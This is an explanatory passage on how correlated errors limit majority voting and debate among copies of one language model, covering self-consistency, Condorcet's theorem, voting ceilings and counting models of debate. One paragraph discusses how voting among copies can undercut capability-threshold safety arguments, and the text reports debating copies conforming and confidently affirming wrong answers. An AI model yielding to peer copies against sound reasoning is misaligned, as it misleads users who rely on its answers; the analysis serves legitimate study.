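# Correlated errors as a limit on voting and debate among copies of one language model

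## How copies of one model vote and debate

Voting and debate are two ways of combining several answers from one language model into a single answer. In a vote, a user runs the model many times on the same question and keeps the most common answer. In a debate, each run also receives the other runs' answers and reasons and then revises its own answer, usually over several rounds. Both methods take more computation than asking once, and they help only if the runs do not all go wrong together, which is a concern because every run uses the same model. Statisticians call errors correlated when one mistake makes another more likely. Researchers can use both probability theory and experiments to study how much such errors limit voting and debate.

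### Why one model gives different answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable token. The usual alternative, sampling, picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.3 is picked about three times in ten. An early pick can change everything after it, because later probabilities depend on the text so far.

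A setting called temperature, written T, controls how much chance enters. The model first gives each token i a raw score z_i, and the software divides the scores by T before turning them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become about 0.84 and 0.16, and at T = 2 about 0.60 and 0.40. At T = 0 the top token gets all the probability, which is greedy decoding, as *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes. Neither a very low nor a very high temperature suits a vote. *CarBoN* (2025) compares drawing many samples at low temperature to buying 100 lottery tickets with the same number. A high temperature explores more solutions but raises the chance of completely wrong ones, according to *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026).

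Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes commercial services whose outputs still vary at that setting. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the post attributes this mainly to changes in server load, which change the number of requests the hardware processes in one batch.

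Random sampling has more opportunities to affect the output when the model writes out its reasoning before answering, a practice known as chain of thought. An eighty-token solution involves eighty random draws, one for each token, and two runs may set up the same problem quite differently.

A copy of a model is a separate run of the same weights (the numbers that training sets), with its own random sampling and its own context (the text it works from). Two copies therefore have the same knowledge and tendencies. Their outputs differ because of random sampling and, once a debate begins, because their contexts also differ.

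### A vote among five samples

A sum about a cyclist shows the procedure. Henry rides 60 miles. He stops after 20 miles, and again 15 miles before the end. How far did he ride between the stops? The correct answer is 25 miles. The question comes from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, who proposed sampling several chains of reasoning from one model and returning the most frequent final answer. Suppose that five samples come out like this:

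| Sample | Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 − 20 − 15 | 25 |
| 2 | 60 − 20, forgetting the last 15 miles | 40 |
| 3 | The second stop is at 60 − 15 = 45, and 45 − 20 = 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 60 − 15, taking the place of the second stop for the distance | 45 |
| 5 | 20 + 15 | 35 |

The two routes to 25 and the slip that leads to 40 are real outputs of a Google model, while the answers 45 and 35 are invented for this example. A program extracts the five final answers and counts them. The answer 25 has two votes and the others have one each, so the vote returns 25. This is usually called a "majority vote", even though the winner here has less than half of the votes. If samples 4 and 5 had also left out the last 15 miles, 40 would have won by three votes to two. The vote would then have returned a shared error, which is a wrong answer that many copies give to the same question.

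Wang and colleagues called the method self-consistency. The largest model they tested was PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Their best-known result is on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. With greedy decoding and a chain of thought, PaLM answered 56.5% of the problems correctly. A vote over 40 samples at temperature 0.7 raised that to 74.4%, a gain of 17.9 percentage points, without further training. The researchers also tested GPT-3 and two other Google models, LaMDA-137B and UL2-20B. UL2-20B, the smallest, gained only 3.2 points on the same problems, from 4.1% to 7.3%.

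A single random sample can be less accurate than greedy decoding, so a vote must make up that loss before it brings any improvement. On AQuA, another set of mathematics problems, UL2 scored 23.6% with greedy decoding, 19.7% with one random sample, and 25.3% with a vote among ten samples. The benefit levels off as more samples are added. Wang and colleagues advise starting with 5 or 10, which brought most of the gain in most of their tests.

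The researchers explain the gain with the hypothesis that correct chains of reasoning, however different, lead to the same answer, while incorrect ones tend to lead to several different wrong answers. The cyclist example above fits this, with three mistakes that led to three different wrong numbers. The hypothesis matters because the model's own probabilities did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers weighted each vote by the probability that PaLM gave to its output (adjusted for length), accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1%, practically the same as with a plain count, because the model rated its various outputs as about equally likely. Agreement among the samples was more informative. On GSM8K, the winning answer was correct more often when a larger share of samples supported it.

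PaLM is an old model now, but self-consistency is still used. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists it as a form of test-time scaling, which means improving a model's answers by using more computation when it answers.

### A debate among three copies

In a vote no copy ever sees another's work. A debate removes that restriction. Three copies, A, B and C, first answer the question about Henry separately. In each round that follows, the software sends every copy a new prompt with the question, the full answers of the other two copies and an instruction to use them in giving an updated answer. One possible course of the debate, again an invented one, is this:

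| Copy | Opening answer | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| B | 40 | 25 | 25 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 25 |

A vote on the opening answers would have returned 40. In round 1, B's prompt includes A's solution, which subtracts the last 15 miles, and B's new answer subtracts them too. C sees one solution for 25 and one for 40, and stays at 40. By round 2 both of the other copies have 25, and C changes to 25 as well, making the final vote unanimous. This is a correction, meaning that the debate turned a wrong initial majority into a correct final one.

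The procedure does not guarantee that the debate moves toward the correct answer. With two solutions for 40 in its prompt, A could just as well have switched to 40 in round 1, and the debate would have ended in a wrong consensus. If two copies had started at 25 and one at 40, the same pressure could even have produced a collapse, in which a correct initial majority becomes a wrong final one. No outside party checks the sums, so the outcome depends on whether the copies respond to good reasoning or to how many copies give each answer.

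Du, Li and colleagues at MIT and Google Brain introduced the procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), inspired by Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*. They distinguish their procedure, which has no judge, from an earlier proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, also called debate, in which AI systems argue before a human who judges the outcome.

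Their main experiments used gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a version of the model behind ChatGPT, mostly with three copies and two rounds. The largest gain in reasoning was on arithmetic expressions with six numbers, such as 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27. One copy alone answered 67.0% of 100 such problems correctly, a vote among three copies 69.0%, and a debate 81.8%. On 100 problems from GSM8K, the figures were 77.0%, 81.0% and 85.0%. The difference between the last two is small, given a margin of error of nearly four points on each. The comparison also favours debate because three copies produce nine answers over an opening and two rounds, while the vote used only three. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, later ran the comparison with equal numbers of answers.

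Du and colleagues print in full a debate that shows how a copy can revise its answer. Two copies were asked for the total number of gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy found the correct total of 595. The other first answered 225, which it reached by trial and error. The correct solution evidently helped the second copy, though not immediately. After first reading it, the copy adopted the figure of 140 rubies but wrongly subtracted 35 from the emeralds, which gave 560. It reached 595 only after the next reading.

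When the prompt made a copy hold to its own solution, the copies took longer to agree and reached better final answers. Du and colleagues found the copies rather "agreeable" in general, and suspected that training on human instructions and preferences might be the cause.

They also report cases in which every copy began with a wrong answer and the debate still reached the right one. If such cases were common, debate would have an advantage over a vote on the same opening answers, because a vote cannot return an answer that nobody gave. But when many copies already gave the same answer to a factual question, it was very hard to persuade any of them to change it. This helps when the answer is right, but presumably it would also make a shared mistake hard to correct. Some debates also settled on a wrong answer, with the copies confidently affirming that it was correct.

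### Condorcet's theorem

The mathematical case for voting dates to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published his jury theorem. The theorem concerns a group that decides by majority between two answers, one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives two premises, that each voter has the same probability p of being correct, greater than one half, and that the voters are correct or incorrect independently of one another. Under those premises, the probability of a correct majority rises as the group grows (through odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

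For n voters, this probability is the sum of the chances of every outcome in which more than half are right:

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), for all k greater than n/2

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If each of five voters is independently correct 60% of the time, the chances of exactly three, four and five correct votes are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the majority is correct with probability about 0.68. That probability rises to about 0.85 with 25 voters and about 0.98 with 101.

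A short proof by Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, explains the rise. Add two voters to an odd group. They can change the result only if the existing vote stands at a margin of one. If the majority is wrong by one vote, both newcomers must be right to rescue it; if it is right by one vote, both must be wrong to overturn it. Counting how often each situation arises, with n = 2m + 1, gives the net gain:

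P(n + 2) − P(n) = C(n, m) × [p(1 − p)]^(m + 1) × (2p − 1)

Every factor is positive except possibly the last, which changes sign at p = 0.5, so adding voters makes a correct majority more likely when p is above 0.5 and less likely when it is below. For p = 0.6, going from one voter to three adds 0.048 to the probability of a correct majority, and going from three to five adds about 0.035. For p = 0.4, the same steps subtract the same amounts. With 25 voters who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 15% of the time.

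These gains from voting also worry AI safety researchers. Some safety arguments rest on the premise that dangerous abilities appear only above some level of capability, so weaker models need fewer precautions. Those arguments are weaker if many copies of a model below that level can form a more capable system, as 25 voters with 60% accuracy can form a group with 85% accuracy. A developer who tested only single runs would then underestimate what someone with enough computing power could do with the same weights. Voting can also be used as a safeguard, and *Bridging Dependence* (2026), a study of correlation in jury theorems, argues that anyone who bases a safety claim on such a voting group must first address the assumption that the voters are independent.

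### The assumption of independence

In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) describe asking one model repeatedly as an application of Condorcet's theorem, but add that real AI advisers are rarely independent. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) likewise attributes the guarantees for self-consistency to the logic of independent votes. Copies of one model may not be independent enough for that logic to apply.

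In a plain vote the copies never communicate, but their errors may still not be independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to infer independence from a lack of communication. Voters who have no influence on one another can still err together if something influences them all, such as a misleading witness whom the whole jury has heard. One juror's error then suggests that the witness misled people, which makes errors by the other jurors more likely. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence premise "notoriously violated" among human voters.

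Copies of a model have many common causes of error, including their shared weights, everything those weights retain from training, and usually the exact wording of the question. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on combining fallible problem-solvers, lists shared training, methods and blind spots as reasons why solvers fail together. In the extreme case, where every copy makes the same mistake whenever any of them does, 25 votes are no more accurate than one. In a debate, the copies also influence one another directly, because each copy's later answers depend on what the others wrote.

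How much a user can infer from agreement also depends on whether the copies' errors are independent. Suppose five independent copies each answer a two-choice question with 60% accuracy. All five are right with probability 0.6^5, or about 0.078, and all five are wrong with probability 0.4^5, or about 0.010, so a unanimous answer is correct about 88% of the time. Sasahara and colleagues point out that shared mistakes can make unanimous wrong answers far more common than this calculation predicts. A user who sees only the five votes cannot tell whether a unanimous answer is right or wrong.

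## What probability theory says about voting with shared errors

A simple probability model shows how copies of a language model can make the same mistakes without communicating. Each question has a probability Q that a sampled answer is correct, which is determined by the copies' shared weights and training. A routine sum might have Q = 0.95, and a question with a common trap might have Q = 0.2. For a given question, the samples are independent, so each is correct with probability Q regardless of whether the others are correct.

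Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, bases the model on a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. The theorem shows that any unlimited series of right and wrong answers behaves as if it had such a Q, provided only that the order of the answers carries no information. Fresh samples from the same weights and prompt meet that condition, but revised answers in a debate do not.

### How differences between questions create correlation

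Suppose someone picks a question at random and gives it to two copies. Each copy is correct with probability μ, the average of Q over all the questions. Both are correct with probability E[Q²], where E means the average over questions. If the copies' errors were independent, that probability would be μ². The gap between the two, E[Q²] − μ², is the variance of Q. Dividing it by μ(1 − μ), the variance of a single right-or-wrong result, gives the error correlation:

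ρ = Var(Q) / (μ(1 − μ))

The correlation therefore comes entirely from variation in Q across questions. If Q is the same for every question, ρ is 0 and Condorcet's theorem applies unchanged. If Q is always either 0 or 1, ρ is 1 and the copies are either all right or all wrong on each question.

For values in between, ρ is a copy's accuracy on questions another copy got right minus its accuracy on questions the other copy got wrong. With μ = 0.7 and ρ = 1/7, a second copy is correct about 74% of the time when the first is correct and 60% of the time when the first is wrong, because a wrong answer is a sign of a harder question.

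Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, splits the variance of a single result into two parts:

μ(1 − μ) = Var(Q) + E[Q(1 − Q)]

Var(Q) is the variation between questions, which all the copies share. E[Q(1 − Q)] is the random variation among answers to the same question, and taking more samples averages out only this part.

### The voting ceiling

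On a single question with two possible answers, Condorcet's theorem applies with p = Q, so a large majority is almost certain to be right if Q is above one half and almost certain to be wrong if it is below. At exactly one half the vote remains a coin toss. Averaging over all the questions gives the voting ceiling, which is the accuracy that a majority vote approaches as the number of samples grows without limit:

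ceiling = (share of questions with Q > 1/2) + 1/2 × (share with Q = 1/2)

A question with Q = 0.51 counts in full toward the ceiling, while a question with Q = 0.49 does not count at all.

When there are more than two possible answers, the correct one only has to be more likely than each wrong answer to win a large majority vote. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, prove that the accuracy of a majority vote converges to the share of questions on which the correct answer is the model's most likely answer. An answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the chains of reasoning that lead to it. The limit depends only on the model's probabilities, so drawing more samples cannot raise it.

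With several possible answers, Q alone no longer determines the outcome of a vote. For example, two questions might each have three options and Q = 0.4. On the first, every wrong sample gives the same answer, which therefore has probability 0.6. On the second, the wrong samples split equally between two answers, each with probability 0.3. By formulas that Liu derives for such cases, a vote among three samples, with ties broken at random, is correct about 35% of the time on the first question and 42% on the second. As the number of samples grows, these figures approach 0% and 100%. If wrong answers scatter, as Wang and colleagues supposed, the vote can be correct even when most samples are wrong.

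The number of samples a vote needs depends on Δ, the correct answer's lead in probability over its nearest rival. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that this number grows in proportion to 1/Δ², so halving the lead quadruples the number of samples. If the correct answer has probability 0.6 and its rival 0.4, the lead is 0.2, and the paper's bound guarantees a correct vote with 95% probability from about 150 samples. For a lead of 0.02, the bound requires about 15,000.

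### Three populations with the same single-sample accuracy

Three invented populations of two-answer questions show how much the ceiling can vary among models with the same average single-sample accuracy, here 0.70. In population A, Q is 0.8 on 75% of the questions and 0.4 on the other 25%. In population B, Q is 1 on 25% and 0.6 on 75%. In population C, Q is 0.9 on 60% and 0.4 on 40%.

Populations A and B also have the same correlation. In both, E[Q²] is 0.52, so the variance of Q is 0.52 − 0.49 = 0.03, and ρ is 0.03/0.21 = 1/7. In population C the variance is 0.06 and ρ is 2/7. The accuracy of a majority vote is as follows:

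| Votes | Population A | Population B | Population C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| 5 | 0.786 | 0.762 | 0.722 |
| 7 | 0.797 | 0.783 | 0.714 |
| 9 | 0.802 | 0.800 | 0.706 |
| 11 | 0.803 | 0.815 | 0.698 |
| 13 | 0.802 | 0.828 | 0.691 |
| 25 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.662 |
| No limit | 0.750 | 1.000 | 0.600 |

Population B keeps improving as votes are added, because the correct answer leads on every question. The improvement is slow because the lead is only 0.2 on most questions. B scores lower than A with three votes but eventually scores 25 percentage points higher.

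Accuracy in population A peaks at 11 votes and then declines toward 0.75. The word "ceiling" is therefore a little misleading, because a vote of moderate size can be more accurate than the limit that larger votes approach. In population C, that limit is lower than the accuracy of a single sample. Voting helps slightly there up to nine votes, but from 11 votes on it is less accurate than a single sample.

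### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

The reversal in population A occurs because extra votes raise accuracy on the easier questions and lower it on the harder ones, and the gain shrinks faster than the loss. In the proof by Shteingart and colleagues, the formula for the effect of adding two voters applies to each question separately and contains Q(1 − Q) raised to a power that grows with the number of votes. Q(1 − Q) is 0.16 for the questions with Q = 0.8 and 0.24 for those with Q = 0.4, so the effect of extra votes shrinks faster on the easier questions. Going from one vote to three adds 0.072 to overall accuracy through the easier questions and subtracts 0.012 through the harder ones. Going from 11 votes to 13 adds only 0.0035 and subtracts 0.0044.

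Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, observed this pattern in GPT-3.5. They gave it multiple-choice questions from several collections and varied the number of samples in the vote. Accuracy rose and then fell on high-school physics questions from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. It also rose and then fell as the number of samples went from 2 to 1,000 on AVERITEC, a set of 500 claims to check, each with four possible verdicts.

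The researchers then separated the questions where the model's most likely answer was correct from those where it was wrong. Voting improved accuracy on the first group and reduced it on the second. For one AVERITEC claim, the model gave the correct verdict in 34% of samples and one particular wrong verdict in 56%, so a vote over many samples almost always picks the wrong one.

For populations with two levels of difficulty and two possible answers, Chen and colleagues also derive the best number of votes. If a share α of the questions has success probability p₁, above one half, and the rest has p₂, below one half, then a curve that rises and then falls has its peak near

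K* = 2 × log[ α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂)) ] / log[ p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁)) ]

For population A, the formula gives 10.8, which agrees with the peak at 11 in the table. In simulated populations, the researchers found the best number exactly where the formula predicted. Their paper's theorem on which populations have rising, falling or reversing curves is printed with some of its conditions interchanged, but their simulations agree with the calculation here. For example, simulated accuracy rose and then fell with p₁ = 0.85 and p₂ = 0.4. With p₁ = 0.65 and p₂ = 0.1, it fell and then rose, because p₂, the value for questions the model usually gets wrong, is now further from one half than p₁, so the losses on those questions come first.

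Mixtures of more than two levels can produce other curves. Liu constructs five populations with a single-sample accuracy of 0.75. In one, accuracy stays at 0.75 for any number of votes, because Q is 1 on three quarters of the questions and 0 on the rest. In another, accuracy falls until five votes, then rises and ends at about 0.79. A third has Q = 1 on 24 of every 49 questions and Q = 0.51 on the others. Its accuracy approaches 1 as votes are added, but is still only about 0.79 at 101 votes. Liu also proves that a curve can change direction infinitely often, although the changes never total more than 0.5.

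Adding votes can change accuracy on individual questions even when the overall accuracy curve is flat. If half of the questions have Q = 0.8 and half have Q = 0.2, overall accuracy is 0.5 for any number of votes. As votes are added, accuracy rises on the first half and falls by the same amount on the second.

### What the effective number of votes measures

A common way to describe the cost of correlation is to convert n correlated votes into a smaller number of independent ones. The conversion starts from the share of votes that are correct, which varies from question to question. For n votes its variance is

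Var(share) = μ(1 − μ) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With independent votes the variance would be μ(1 − μ)/n. The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes that would give the same variance as the correlated ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, the effective number of votes approaches 1/ρ. In populations A and B, where ρ is 1/7, 11 votes count as about 4.5 independent votes, 25 count as about 5.6, and no number counts as more than 7.

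Zhu (2018), in *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?*, shows that this limit depends on how the votes are correlated. The votes in the paper come from classifiers, which are programs that sort items into two classes. If each classifier is strongly correlated with only a few others, the variance of the vote share still shrinks toward zero as more classifiers vote, though more slowly than with independent votes. If every pair is equally correlated, the variance never falls below a fixed level. Samples from one model on a random question are equally correlated in this way.

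The effective number does not set a limit on accuracy, as worked populations A and B show. Seven independent votes, each correct 70% of the time, give a correct majority with probability 0.874. If the effective number determined accuracy, neither population could do better than that. Population A never gets above 0.803, but B passes 0.874 at 23 votes and continues toward 1.

With many votes, the correct share in population A settles near 0.8 on some questions and near 0.4 on others, while in population B it settles near 1 or near 0.6. The standard deviation of the share is about 0.17 in both populations. A majority vote is correct only when that share is above one half, and the effective number contains no information about whether it is.

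Correlation alone therefore sets no ceiling below 1. *Odds Law* likewise concludes that if shared circumstances never push the voters' accuracy below one half, correlation only slows the vote's approach to the correct answer. A ceiling below 1 can also occur without correlation. If Q is 0.4 on every two-answer question, ρ is 0 and the ceiling is 0. With or without correlation, the ceiling is below 1 because a wrong answer is more likely than the right one on some questions.

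### The shared-cause floor

*Odds Law* expresses the limit as a floor on the error rate. It combines everything the voters have in common into a single hidden factor, S, and writes p(S) for each voter's accuracy given S. As the number of votes grows, the probability of a wrong majority approaches the probability that p(S) is below one half (ignoring exact ties). For copies of one model, S includes the question, so the floor is 1 minus the voting ceiling. The floor is 0.25 in population A, zero in B and 0.40 in C.

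A bias toward one answer is one such cause. Suppose a model answers "yes" 90% of the time when the correct answer is yes and 60% of the time when it is no, and both kinds of question are equally common. A single sample is correct 65% of the time. A majority vote over many samples gives "yes" for nearly every question, so it is correct only about half of the time. Zhu finds that, when the two classes are equally common, voters who beat random guessing overall may still not benefit from voting, and that they should also be right at least half of the time within each class.

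To calculate a floor in practice, researchers need to assume something about how difficulty varies. A popular assumption is the Gaussian copula, which models each voter's result with a hidden score drawn from a bell curve. Part of the score is common to all the voters and part is particular to each one:

score = √γ × S + √(1 − γ) × individual noise

The voter is correct when the score is below a threshold, which sets the average accuracy μ. The number γ is the correlation between the hidden scores. It is not the same as ρ, the correlation between right-or-wrong results, and is usually larger. As the number of voters grows, the error rate approaches

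floor = Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √γ )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, who applied the model to committees of different language models, prove that even the best possible rule for combining the votes cannot get below this floor.

For a model with μ = 0.7 and ρ = 1/7, like populations A and B, γ is about 0.24 and the floor is about 0.14. This puts the ceiling at about 0.86, between A's 0.75 and B's 1. Under this assumption, the floor is above zero whenever γ is, because the assumed bell curve always includes a few extremely hard questions. Population B has none, so its floor is zero. We cannot tell from the correlation alone which of these cases applies to a real model.

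### What two calls per question can show

Measuring Q for every question would take many samples per question. In his paper on two calls, Liu asks how much a developer can learn from only two samples per question, using two-answer questions whose correct answers are known. The developer records how often both samples, exactly one or neither is correct. In both populations A and B, these frequencies are 0.52, 0.36 and 0.12. If the set of questions is large enough, the frequencies determine μ and ρ exactly, but many different populations produce the same frequencies.

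The accuracy of a three-vote majority is 3E[Q²] − 2E[Q³]. Two samples reveal E[Q²] but not E[Q³], which can vary only within a certain range. With s = μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ), Liu derives these bounds:

lowest three-vote accuracy = μ + s × (2μ(1 − ρ) − 1)

highest three-vote accuracy = μ + s × (2μ + 2ρ(1 − μ) − 1)

For μ = 0.7 and ρ = 1/7, accuracy with three votes can range from 0.736 to 0.787. Population B has the lowest accuracy in this range, even though it has the highest possible ceiling. Accuracy is highest when the model always fails on about 6% of the questions and has Q of about 0.74 on the others. For any μ and ρ, the two bounds differ by at most 0.125.

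The lower bound also shows when three votes are certain to beat one. If μ is above one half, every population with the observed frequencies gains from three votes exactly when

ρ < 1 − 1/(2μ)

In the recorded results, pairs with one correct answer must be more than twice as common as pairs with none. Populations A and B pass this test, with frequencies of 0.36 and 0.12. Population C is exactly on the boundary, with frequencies of 0.30 and 0.15. The table above shows that C does gain from three votes, but the results of two calls per question could not have guaranteed that gain.

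Liu tested the method with three small models, Llama 3.1-8B, Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, on two yes-or-no tasks: deciding whether two questions are duplicates and deciding whether a sentence answers a question. In two settings with temperature 2 and 6,144 questions each, the two-call results implied gains of at least 0.70 and 0.72 percentage points from three votes, at a joint confidence level of 95%. Liu then drew a third sample on 1,024 of the questions in each setting and observed gains of 3.22 and 4.65 points. The bounds were correct but cautious, as expected, because they must allow for the worst population as well as sampling error.

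The method can also show that voting is not worth the extra computation. Voting with three samples cannot change accuracy by more than half the rate at which one of two samples is right and the other is wrong. On one task, two samples from Qwen at temperature 0.2 differed in this way on only about 0.6% of the questions, and Liu could rule out a gain of more than 0.46 points from three votes. More variable models had more to gain. Phi-4-mini at temperature 2 was 0.86 points less accurate than Llama at temperature 0.2 when each used one sample, but 1.04 points more accurate when each used five votes.

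Two calls constrain the ceiling much less tightly. For μ = 0.7 and ρ = 1/7, Liu's bounds allow a ceiling anywhere from 4/7 (about 0.57) to 1. The low end occurs when Q is just under one half on three questions in seven and about 0.85 on the others. Two-call results that guarantee a gain from three votes are therefore compatible with a ceiling well below the accuracy of a single sample.

A high correlation lowers the maximum possible ceiling. When μ is greater than one half, the ceiling cannot exceed 3μ − 2E[Q²], which falls below 1 once ρ is greater than 1 − 1/(2μ). Correlation above that threshold proves that the wrong answer leads on some questions, though it does not cause the limit. At μ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.5, for example, the ceiling lies between 0.49 and 0.91.

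Developers who want a single forecast instead of a range have to assume a shape for the distribution of Q. Liu fitted a bell-curve model of difficulty, mathematically the same as the Gaussian copula above, to the two-call results from 18 combinations of task, model and temperature. Its forecasts for three and five votes were off by about 0.2 percentage points on average. That is good accuracy, but it does not show whether the forecasts are accurate for large numbers of votes, where the assumed shape matters most.

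In *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, Liu proves that five samples per question are enough to determine the accuracy of votes among up to five copies, but in general not the accuracy of larger votes, however many questions the test includes. No fixed number of samples per question determines the ceiling without further assumptions. A question with Q = 0.501 and one with Q = 0.499 give almost identical results in any test of practical size, yet a large enough vote will get the first right and the second wrong.

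## What mathematical models of debate predict

In a plain vote, a question's success probability Q is fixed, but in a debate the chance of a correct answer can change from round to round. Several mathematical models of this change give different predictions about whether debate helps, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how a copy uses the other copies' answers.

### Copies that only count answers

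*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) models debate as counting. For a given question, each copy has a weight for every possible answer and gives an answer with probability proportional to that answer's weight. After each round, a copy adds one unit to an answer's weight for every copy that gave that answer, including itself. A copy's belief in the correct answer is that answer's share of the total weight, which equals Q before the debate starts.

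Suppose three identical copies each begin with a weight of 2 on the correct answer and 3 on a wrong one, so their belief is 0.4. All three answer, and each copy sees all the answers. One round can then go in four ways:

| Correct answers | Probability | New weights (correct, wrong) | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.216 | 2, 6 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.432 | 3, 5 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.288 | 4, 4 | 0.500 |
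| 3 | 0.064 | 5, 3 | 0.625 |

The belief changes in every row, but its probability-weighted average is still 0.400. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale, meaning that the expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals the current value.

The general proof is short. Let W be a copy's total weight, p its belief and n the number of answers it sees. The correct answer has weight pW, and on average np of the n answers are correct, so

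expected new belief = (pW + np) / (W + n) = p

The same calculation applies to the next round, whatever happened in the previous one. Choi and colleagues compare the process to Pólya's urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour. An early run of one colour makes that colour more common later, but neither colour has an advantage on average.

The proof requires each copy's belief to equal the average belief of the copies whose answers it receives. Identical copies that all receive one another's answers meet this condition because their weights always stay the same. If the copies are arranged in a line and receive only their neighbours' answers, their beliefs can diverge and the condition can fail.

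### From one copy's belief to the vote

Choi and colleagues conclude that majority voting accounts for essentially all of the accuracy gained from debate. However, their theorem concerns a single copy's belief, and the accuracy of a vote can change while that belief stays constant on average. In the example above, a majority vote is correct with probability 0.352 on the three opening answers and 0.358 on the answers given after one round of debate. If the starting weights are instead 3 on the correct answer and 2 on the wrong one, the probability falls from 0.648 to 0.642.

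In both cases the vote's accuracy moves toward that of a single copy. All three copies have added the same random counts to their weights, so their new answers are correlated even on a single question. The effect is larger when the starting weights are small, because each new answer then counts for more. With starting weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the vote's accuracy falls from 0.648 to about 0.626 after one round. In these examples, debate therefore slightly lowers the vote's accuracy when the correct answer starts ahead and slightly raises it when the correct answer starts behind.

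To test the model, Choi and colleagues ran debates among five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1-8B and tracked the copies' average accuracy. They describe the results as essentially flat. That description fits Qwen on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, where accuracy was 79.0% in round 1 and 78.7% in round 5. Qwen's accuracy on 126 formal logic questions, however, fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. Llama's accuracy on arithmetic rose from 63.4% to 69.8% between the first two rounds.

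These measurements also appear to begin after the copies have exchanged answers once. Without debate, a single copy of Qwen answered 81.4% of the arithmetic questions correctly, but the average in round 1 was 54.0%. If round 1 is the first exchange, as the paper's notation suggests, the largest change in accuracy came in that exchange, and accuracy stayed roughly flat afterwards. Some of the drop could be an artefact of how a program extracted the final answers, since the paper also reports that a different extraction method changed a single copy's score on GSM8K by about 21 percentage points.

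### What the counting model leaves out

The expected belief stays constant because every answer adds one unit, whether it is right or wrong. The reasons a copy gives for its answer have no effect, so a correct proof and a careless guess count equally if they end in the same answer.

In the model, each copy updates its beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. The evidence is how often copies give each answer, and the update does not take into account which answer is true. If two copies make the same mistake, a third copy therefore becomes more confident in the wrong answer, even if it could find the error by reading their work.

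With a small change to the rule, the belief is no longer a martingale. Suppose the copies in the first example sometimes notice errors, so that a wrong answer adds only half a unit on average. If every wrong answer adds exactly half a unit, the expected belief rises from 0.400 to about 0.445 in one round. If wrong answers are instead more persuasive and correct ones add only half a unit, the expected belief falls to about 0.356. The theorem describes a debate in which no copy checks anything, and it does not show that checking is impossible. Only experiments can show whether copies of a real model check one another's reasoning well enough to affect the result.

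*When does debate help a weak judge?* makes a similar distinction for a model that judges answers with a critic's help. The paper recommends checking whether the judge uses a critique to verify the answer or simply accepts it as testimony before relying on such a debate. In its tests on code and logic, most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and removing the later rebuttals made almost no difference.

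Choi and colleagues also tested the effect of a bias toward correct answers. In one version of the debate, software with access to the answer key froze a copy's answer as soon as it was correct. After five rounds, Qwen's accuracy on formal logic was 68.3%, compared with 50.0% in an ordinary debate. Because each copy had several chances to reach the correct answer and could not change it afterwards, the gain does not show that copies can recognise correct answers by themselves. Two practical versions favoured the previous round's majority instead. They improved on ordinary debate, but their average accuracy remained below that of a plain vote.

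### Weighting answers by confidence

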